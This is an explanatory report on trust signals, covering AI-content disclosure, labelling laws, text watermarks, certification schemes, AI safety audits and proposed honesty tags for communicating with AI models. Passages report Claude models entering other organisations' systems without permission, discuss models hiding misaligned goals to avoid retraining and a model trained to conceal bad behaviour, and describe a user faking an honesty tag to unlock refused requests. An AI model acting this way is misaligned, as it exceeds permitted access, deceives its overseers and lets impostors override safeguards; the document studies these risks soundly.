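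*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators on a platform who choose whether to use AI and then whether to disclose it. Viewers value labelled content less, but the platform detects some of the creators who conceal AI use, and those creators suffer a penalty and a further loss of trust. A disclosure rule raises the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap. If the content is poor, the rule mainly discourages AI use without improving what viewers see. If it is excellent, viewers' lower valuation of labelled content drives away good work. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to dropping the rule. Creators as a group lose from mandatory disclosure even where the platform gains, which suggests that many will comply reluctantly.

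#### When disclosure costs little or nothing

Disclosure does not always carry a penalty. Wang and Liang cite research on short videos in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage if they thought the AI was capable, and another study in which people kept trusting a cloned voice after learning it was artificial. In an experiment with abstracts of scientific papers, machine-learning experts who knew which versions were written or edited by AI rated all the versions higher than experts who had to guess. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, attribute this result to readers speculating about a text's origins, instead of judging its quality, when disclosure is missing.

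*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how statements about AI use affect the ratings AI reviewers give to papers. The study took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews of the different versions. None rated papers significantly differently when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research than when it said the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three did so when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

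These results suggest that the penalty depends mostly on how much of the work readers think the AI replaced. Readers may not penalize a disclosed grammar check at all, but they heavily penalize text disclosed as written entirely by AI. Authors seem to respond to this difference. In nearly 14,000 disclosure statements from two computer-science conferences, Mohapatra and Pruthi found that authors most often mentioned polishing text and editing code, tasks that researchers consider less in need of disclosure than designing a study. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

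Such widespread silence weakens the second reward. If 40 authors say nothing for every one who discloses, a sensible reader learns almost nothing from a missing statement. The implied authenticity effect occurs only when labels are common enough for people to draw conclusions from their absence. Laws that make labels common will therefore reduce deception but also increase the credibility of any AI-generated content that remains unlabeled.

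### The labelling rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI generators to ensure that software can identify their images, audio, video and text as artificial. Organisations that publish this content must visibly disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

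The marking duty had only just begun to apply to all generators by early December 2026. An amendment adopted in June gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, says a further duty to make watermark detection work across different companies' systems does not apply until 2 February 2027.

A code of practice lists measures that companies can adopt to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission stresses that the law also binds companies that don't sign, and they must prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The companies that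 haven't signed may still mark their output, but they have not promised to do so in the way the code describes.

China's rules are broader. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They also penalise removing a label or labelling human-made content as AI-generated. People generally have no reason to fake an AI label, but the second penalty covers exceptions, such as a politician caught on camera who tries to discredit the recording by labelling it as AI-generated.

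California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users, and it doesn't cover text. It requires these companies, from 2 August 2026, to embed hidden data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users any origin data they find in a file, and forbids websites that host AI models from knowingly offering generators that omit the required marks.

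None of these laws reaches everyone. A person can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, run it at home and switch off any watermarking. Companies with no business in Europe have little reason to follow European rules. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that both will remain sources of unmarked text, as will "humanising" apps, which reword AI writing to get it past detectors. People and companies that produce unmarked text in these ways are the defectors, and they gain if readers start to treat unmarked content as human.

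This effect arises when platforms turn hidden marks into visible labels. Hidden marks alone don't create it, because a reader who never sees a mark can't notice that it is missing. According to Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose view Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, AI providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible, and engagement drops significantly once people know that something is AI-generated. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to make labels hard to see.

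### Watermarks in text

Developers hide watermarks in a text's choice of words, because text has no pixels or metadata to hide them in. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and a random number normally determines which one the model uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match those the key would have produced. The check relies on many matches rather than one, since hundreds are very unlikely to occur by chance.

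The method needs text where several word choices are possible, so it does poorly on short passages, on factual statements where only one word is right, and on much computer code. Providers and the drafters of the European code settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A positive result shows only that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, probably processed the text at some point. The author may have come up with every idea in it and asked Claude to translate it.

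Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry it, although on six older ones the mark may fail if the user changes settings that control the randomness of word choice. Google also watermarks text from its Gemini models (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI has gone more slowly. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT推出文字水印，GPT-6提速50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the watermark is off by default for developers who build on OpenAI's models, and that ChatGPT would not apply it worldwide at first.

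Complying early hurt Anthropic. According to Monash Lens, many users cancelled their subscriptions after the announcement, and some of them feared that readers would take a watermark as proof that the AI had done all the work. InfoQ reports that within hours developers were releasing tools to counter the watermark.

A text watermark does not take much effort to remove. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI's system detects about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when tuned to mistakenly flag 1% of human-written ones, but only 17% once someone has replaced a quarter of the words.

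Editing watermarked text makes a clean result weaker evidence that a human wrote it. If a teacher receives equal numbers of human essays and watermarked AI essays, and the students leave the AI text alone, Bayes' rule gives an essay that passes the detector an 83% chance of being human. If the students change a quarter of the words, the chance is 54%, barely above the 50% chance without a detector. A teacher who expects unedited text will therefore trust the edited essays far too much. Readers make the same mistake when they go on believing 91% of unlabelled posts while new fakes arrive.

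The same figures show that fear of exposure can be a weak deterrent. If disclosure lowers a reader's trust by 20% and every text is checked, then at a detection rate of 80%, exposure has to lower trust by more than 25% to make concealment worse than disclosing. At a detection rate of 17%, it would have to lower trust by about 118%, which is impossible. Against people who edit, a watermark needs to be backed by a penalty other than embarrassment, such as a fine or a failed course.

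Each company also has its own key. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from ChatGPT, so a publisher who wants to rule out AI must run a separate check for every developer. Anthropic has so far opened its text detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. This makes it harder for people trying to avoid detection to test their edits, but it also means that ordinary readers can't check text themselves. The European duty on shared detection should make checking easier for the companies it covers, but it won't help identify text that never had a watermark.

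### Signing real recordings instead

Another approach is to mark real content. A camera can sign each picture when it takes it, using the content credentials described in the previous section, so that people can be wary of unsigned pictures. If nobody can forge a signature and readers believe every signed post, the results for the feed of 50 real and 50 fake posts mirror those for AI labels.

| | No real posts signed | Half signed | Nine tenths signed |
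|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an unsigned post | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Successful deceptions | 25 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| Real posts that readers believe | 25 | 33.3 | 45.5 |

The totals are the same as before, but the incentives are reversed. When nine tenths of real posts carry signatures, an honest photographer gains 91 percentage points of belief by adding one, as much as a deceiver gained by omitting the label when nine tenths of AI posts carried labels. Each new signature also lowers the payoff from an unsigned fake. Unlike a labelling norm, which needs the cooperation of people who may want to deceive, signing requires effort from people who want to be believed.

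Signing also limits deception much better when many new fakes arrive. With only 5 unsigned real posts left, readers who keep adjusting their trust in unsigned posts will believe fewer than 5 fakes in total, however many arrive. Even if readers stop adjusting and keep believing 9% of unsigned posts, it would take more than 275 fakes to bring deceptions back above 25, compared with 28 under labelling.

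Some experimental evidence supports positive marks. In the 2020 study of headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers added "Verified" labels to some headlines alongside the warnings. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test a "Human-made" label in their own experiment, but they suggest testing one on images in the same way.

The arithmetic depends on readers noticing a missing signature, and the experiments with the browser padlock give little reason to expect that they will. Readers would also be wrong to dismiss unsigned pictures until most real ones carry signatures. Many signed pictures will lose their signatures before readers see them, because taking a screenshot or converting a file can strip the metadata. Platforms would have to preserve signatures and warn readers when one is missing, as browsers now warn users about unencrypted sites.

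Mistakes also harm different people under the two schemes. Labelling leaves readers believing some fakes, and signing also leads them to reject some real pictures. Those pictures will come disproportionately from people with old phones and from witnesses who are afraid to attach a traceable signature to a video of police violence. A scheme that let cameras prove they were genuine without identifying their owners would help the witnesses, but not the people with old phones.

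A signature can show that a particular camera recorded a file, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI image. If signed pictures become as credible as the table assumes, forgers will gain a lot from this trick, and the scheme will have the same problems as any other trusted mark. Depth sensors can make the trick harder by detecting the flat screen. The presence of a credential doesn't show that a picture is real either, because Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to image files that Claude produces.

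For photographs and video of public events, signing still looks like the better investment, because news agencies have a clear interest in adopting it and can do so without waiting for anyone else. California law should widen its use, since from 2028 makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users embed origin data. Signing doesn't help with text, because a keyboard that certified every keystroke would also certify an AI-written essay that someone had retyped.

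## Voluntary certification and the firms that join it

Trade associations and private certifiers offer marks that cover a whole company, rather than a single file as a camera's signature does. The company usually applies, pays a fee and displays the mark to customers. If a certifier is willing to sell its mark to careless companies, they don't need to forge it.

### Why careless firms apply

Suppose a market contains 80 careful firms and 20 careless ones. A certifier charges each applicant 10 for a check, which careful firms always pass, and gives a badge to those that pass. Forty of the careful firms are well known and already trusted by their customers, so they don't apply, because a badge would bring in only 5 of extra business. The other 40 careful firms are less well known and would gain 15. A careless firm would gain 40, because the badge reassures customers who would otherwise look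 into its conduct and leave.

A careless firm's payoff from applying is P × 40 − 10, where P is its chance of passing, so it applies whenever P is above 25%.

| | Lax check (catches 10% of careless applicants) | Strict check (catches 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firm's payoff from applying | 26 | −6 |
| Careless firms that get the badge | 18 | 0 |
| Careless share of firms with the badge | 31% | 0% |
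| Careless share of firms without it | 5% | 33% |

Under the lax check, customers would do better to avoid firms with the badge than to look for them. The strict check would let two careless firms through if all 20 applied, but at those odds none of them applies. The check has to get stricter as the badge becomes more valuable. If the badge were worth 80 to a careless firm, the certifier would have to catch seven in eight careless applicants to deter such firms from applying.

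Careful members supply the badge's value and careless ones share it, as in Akerlof's car market.

### Website seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier whose members included Microsoft and eBay. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

The sample was about half a million of the most visited websites, according to a large US internet provider. Edelman took evidence of their conduct from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware, and checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman classed sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy. Edelman sat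 on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and for the type of address, such as .com or .org. Sites with forms and downloads can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than plain pages can, so Edelman also compared those sites alone. TRUSTe's members still did worse, but the estimated effect was about half as large as in the raw comparison, so some of the gap probably came from members running more complicated sites.

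BBBOnline, the Better Business Bureau's scheme, examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnline applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. This difference is suggestive but not statistically significant. The paper reports that the advantage holds among sites with forms or downloads, but the coefficient printed for those sites is negative and also not significant. Strictness also kept the scheme small. Applicants faced a backlog, BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates in all, and it later closed the programme to newcomers.

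If TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign, users should have learned to ignore it, and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so they keep trusting a seal because its early members behaved well, even after worse ones join. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, none of its 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% of all 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman had only recent ratings and assumed that sites had not changed. The data may also omit bad members that closed before SiteAdvisor could test them, which would exaggerate the rise.

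TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since it charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from a site it turned away. By its own count, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

When Edelman released an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something before getting the seal. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. TRUSTe said that of the four sites the study named as bad members, two had since left, one had never been a member and was publicly listed because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new test. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*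 that the two departed members had held the seal for at least 8 and 13 months.

The point about privacy is partly valid. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so SiteAdvisor was testing something that TRUSTe did not certify. But the seal still misleads users who take it as a general assurance, as the browser padlock does.

The other objections don't vindicate the seal. Edelman names six sister sites of the wrongly listed one that were also on the list. Even if all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them leaves 43 out of 917, or 4.7%. If the 12% of applicants that TRUSTe rejected were all untrustworthy, about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy. TRUSTe would have been screening quite well, but very large numbers of bad sites would have been applying for its seal.

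### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

An industry can also give a badge to all the members of its trade association at once. The US chemical industry's reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices, and made the programme a condition of membership. In a chapter on such codes, Nash finds that they emerged only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

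Responsible Care required firms to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the norm for its size and line of business.

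Members polluted more than comparable non-members. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. King and Lenox's study is good evidence that the program covered dirtier firms, but not that it attracted them through adverse selection. The association dates from 1872, and most members had joined it long before the program existed. King and Lenox also found little difference between existing members and the firms that joined or left after 1990, and no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join.

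The two main analyses disagree about the effect of membership, but neither found a benefit. In one, members cut their emissions relative to similar facilities more slowly than non-members did. The other controlled for fixed differences between firms and found no significant effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

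The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half during the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to firms outside it. If so, a weak badge would have lowered q, the chance of being caught in the payoff expression, for careless members and raised it for all firms without the badge.

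King and Lenox proposed that such programmes need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and compared them with the nuclear industry. Its self-regulatory body could report a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' environmental codes, and their study is usually cited as evidence that a credible threat of expulsion keeps dirtier firms from joining at higher rates than cleaner ones. But the four programmes differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expulsion. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on the same research and lists adverse selection, members who shirk and firms that free ride among the main obstacles.

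The chemical industry had tightened its rules by 2002, replacing the original codes and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

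### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. A framework sets out levels of risk and the safeguards a company will apply when a model reaches each one. As in Responsible Care, each company writes its own targets and judges whether it has met them.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reviews how well four companies had kept their commitments by early 2026. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises, so the review can't show how often companies kept them.

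Elon Musk's company xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding.

OpenAI's framework required any model with high cybersecurity capability to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed in that category, and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test for.

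Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. The same month, it released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about evaluations, Google first pointed to those for the older model, then said it had carried out more but had not published them at the time. Anthropic instead dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, citing competitors who had made no such promise.

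The main trouble here is that signing brings a company the same credit whatever it does afterwards. Adverse selection matters less, because the major US developers all signed, whether they were careful or not. California and New York now require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but the companies still write them, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The arrangement also penalises companies that make precise commitments. Anyone could see that xAI had broken its rule because it had published both a numerical threshold and its score. It is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Gallagher reports that before California's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate and much vaguer framework to comply with it, and left its detailed policy outside the law's scope.

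### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

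Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give "the American people and our customers confidence", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An audit that gives customers confidence works as a badge, so the questions about TRUSTe also apply to it.

#### Who chooses the auditor

The companies agreed in December to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives it the same leverage over the auditor that TRUSTe's members had over TRUSTe.

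Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord prevents neither practice.

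The market for audits can also suffer from adverse selection. A careful auditor takes longer, charges more and is more likely to report something unwelcome, while a careless one can offer a cheap pass. Both can describe their clients as "independently audited", a phrase that customers trust because of the careful auditors' work. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules that protect careful auditors from being undercut.

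Politics may also affect which evaluator a company chooses. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A company that wanted an easier audit could cite this criticism as a respectable reason to avoid a demanding evaluator.

#### What the auditor may see

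OpenAI has given the most detailed answer so far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and it presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four good choices. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to the staff responsible.

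Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

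These terms are much better than TRUSTe's reliance on self-assessment. They still fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The four arrangements also differ a good deal. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it will examine, whereas Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

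Even an auditor with full access may lack good tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

#### Whether a company can lose its standing

None of the accord's four layers provides for removing a signatory. A committee of each company's own board reviews its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will only "aim" to hold the committees' first meetings by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor has reported.

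AI companies may set up a stronger body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The authority oversees American stockbrokers and can expel them from the business, a power that Responsible Care never used and the accord lacks.

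### When a missing badge is a warning

Certification can also work against defectors. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes honesty standards for AI systems, argues that people will treat a missing certificate as a warning if certificates are easy to verify.

Under the strict check in the earlier table, a third of the firms without the badge are careless, compared with a fifth of all firms in the market. A missing badge is therefore a warning, but a fairly weak one because the 40 household names stayed out. If they joined, every firm left outside would be careless. Under a lax check, their membership would instead help careless firms, which could exploit the badge's added credibility.

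People can infer little from a missing badge when most careful firms lack one too. Fewer than one in 500 of the websites in Edelman's sample carried TRUSTe's seal. Certification is more promising for advanced AI, because so few companies develop the leading models that a company without an audit would soon stand out.

Verification is the harder condition because outsiders can't easily see whether a safeguard works. They can see whether a company has published a framework or named an auditor by a given date, which is how xAI's six-month delay came to light. The accord will therefore expose a company that hires no auditor, but not one that hires a lenient auditor. Reports that list what the auditor asked for and did not get would help, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is a useful precedent.

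### The cost of publishing bad results

Audits make careful companies more vulnerable if the audit reports are public and rivals' problems stay hidden. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had to explain incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

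All three companies signed the accord at the White House soon after these disclosures, so the disclosures did not shut them out of political favour. Every signatory committed to stopping its models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, including companies that had disclosed no such incident. The disclosures may still have reduced support for the three, but nobody can observe how officials would have treated them otherwise.

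The effect on customers is even harder to judge from this episode. Three of the largest developers disclosed incidents at around the same time, so worried customers had few obvious alternatives. A better test would track one company's sales after it disclosed an incident and its rivals did not. People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less, which suggests that such a company would lose some business, but admitting that AI helped with a paragraph is very different from admitting to a break-in.

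Bad test results can harm a company even if no customer leaves. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding such capabilities could force the company to slow down while competitors kept building. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A company with no such policy does not face this pressure, and a company that runs no tests has no results to report.

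Compulsory reporting removes much of the advantage that firms gain by disclosing less. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other firms because federal law required chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. AI developers that test thoroughly and publish what they find would benefit from a similar rule, because without one they can look more dangerous than rivals that do neither.

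## Promises of honesty to AI systems

Anyone can raise a white flag, and the soldiers who see it have only moments to decide whether to believe it. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* explains that the law protects people who surrender because beaten soldiers would otherwise have no reason to give up and would fight to the death. But the more reliably an army spares people who surrender, the better a false surrender works against it.

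Some AI safety researchers want developers to have a similar signal for AI models, one that guarantees the developer is telling the truth. If models learned to rely on it, anyone who could imitate it would benefit.

### False surrender

The laws of war ban false surrender only narrowly. Article 37 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the laws of war entitle that enemy to protection or require him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Examples include faking a surrender, a wound or civilian status, and wearing United Nations insignia. Article 38 separately forbids misuse of the flag of truce, whether or not anyone is hurt.

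Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation remain lawful because they don't exploit trust in legal protection. A gunner fooled by a dummy tank learns to look harder at tanks, but false surrenders teach soldiers to shoot people who are surrendering. *Law-of-War Perfidy*, a 2014 law article, argues that the laws of war probably couldn't work without rules against perfidy. It also criticizes states for narrowing the ban until it suits legal advisers better than soldiers.

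During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji in early 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept the surrender, Iraqi troops hidden on both sides of the street opened fire. The US Defense Department treated this as perfidy in an account reprinted in the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law* (2005). It reported that such incidents made coalition troops more cautious in the ground offensive but had no major effect on operations.

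The angriest reaction was to a different story, that Iraqi tanks had approached with their turrets reversed, as if surrendering, and then opened fire. "There ain't going to be no next time," one American soldier said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soldiers Furious Over Report of Trickery* (1991). The Defense Department later concluded that this was not perfidy, because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender. According to the newspaper, however, American leaflets had apparently told Iraqi crews to use that signal. The army quickly revised the leaflets to tell crews to walk in front of their tanks as well, which made the signal harder to fake. An unconfirmed report was enough to make soldiers distrust the signal, though their comments that week don't show how they treated Iraqis who surrendered later.

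### Why make promises to a model?

Training can leave a model with goals that its developers did not intend, and the model may hide them if revealing them would lead the developers to retrain or withdraw it. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) suggests that developers could pay such a model to reveal its goals, show its full abilities in tests, or help monitor other models. Payment might be computing time or money to give to causes it favours. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a longer deal in which a model would be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would compensate it later if they could verify that it had complied.

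The argument applies to any model that acts as though it had goals and weighs offers against them, even though nobody knows whether a model can want anything the way a person does.

Such a model would have good reason to reject the offer. Developers routinely test models with invented scenarios, and they control almost everything a model sees. Customers can pose as the developer, and no law forbids defrauding an AI system.

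Researchers have tested models with such offers. In one experiment on a model trained to hide bad behaviour, the researchers did nothing to keep their side of the deal even when the model confessed, and Finnveden advises against repeating this. Ryan Greenblatt later offered Anthropic's Claude a deal for revealing its objections to its training. The main promises were kept, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Finnveden thinks anyone making a future offer should tell the model which promises are firm and warn it that other information may be false.

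### Finnveden's three proposals

Under the first proposal, "no deception about deals", a developer would list the situations in which it might someday need a model's trust. It would not lie in those situations or stage convincing imitations of them. Finnveden admits that the boundary is vague and tried but failed to find a sharper one.

The second proposal is an "honesty string", a sequence of characters that the developer promises to use only when being honest. Researchers could still stage any scenario they liked, provided they left the string out.

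Finnveden's third proposal is that if a model does something it reasonably believes will help people at its own expense, the developer would later try to compensate it. A model that expected this could act on an offer without working out whether the offer was real. Developers would have to save old models, and ideally their prompts, to make later compensation possible. A company could not make up the loss to a model that gave up a good chance of taking over the world, and later compensation would not matter to a model that cares only about the coming year.

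These proposals allow much the same deceptions that the laws of war permit as ruses. Developers could still train models on false instructions for making weapons, mislead them about security measures, and tempt them with fake chances to misbehave. Finnveden argues that these deceptions differ enough from honest negotiation that they don't undermine its credibility.

Compensating models for being deceived also has a weakness. A model that expects the developer to cover its losses has less reason to check who is making an offer. An impostor would benefit from this without copying any string, and the developer might have to pay for the damage.

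### How the honesty tag would work

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, turns these ideas into a detailed policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. Forethought published it on 6 May after a few days' work and calls it a rough note. The note names no developer that has adopted the proposed policy and reports no tests of whether it would work.

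An honesty tag is a pair of reserved strings placed before and after a statement. MAGMA promises not to put an intentional lie between them. The promise excludes pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, because that text may include people discussing the tag and saying false things around it. It also excludes certain security tests on models that know not to trust the tag.

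MAGMA must first teach the model about the tag. The pre-training text includes public discussion of the policy and, where practical, internal records such as staff messages and logs of the tag's use. Staff may not remove evidence of violations. Forethought hopes that a capable model could tell real discussion from invented material, or would think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake so much. Later training teaches the model what the tag means and how to tell it from similar strings with different spacing or capital letters.

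Only designated staff, called Honesty Protocol Administrators, can use the tag. The security team filters it out of everything else the model receives, including customers' messages and input from the company's own tools. The team can search for the tag and close variants, or give the tag its own token, the basic unit in which a model reads text, and block that token for everyone else.

MAGMA logs every authorised use and every unauthorised one it knows about. Each quarter, a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report on whether the company followed the policy. The company also promises not to retaliate against staff who expose violations.

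Forethought wants the tag to be rare. If a developer attached it to routine instructions, models could start to treat untagged instructions as probable lies, much as readers draw conclusions from a missing AI label. Tests that depend on a model responding to an invented scenario as if it were real would then stop working.

### What an impostor would gain

Someone outside the company could benefit from making a false tagged statement. For example, a user might use one to claim that the developer had authorised a request the model would normally refuse.

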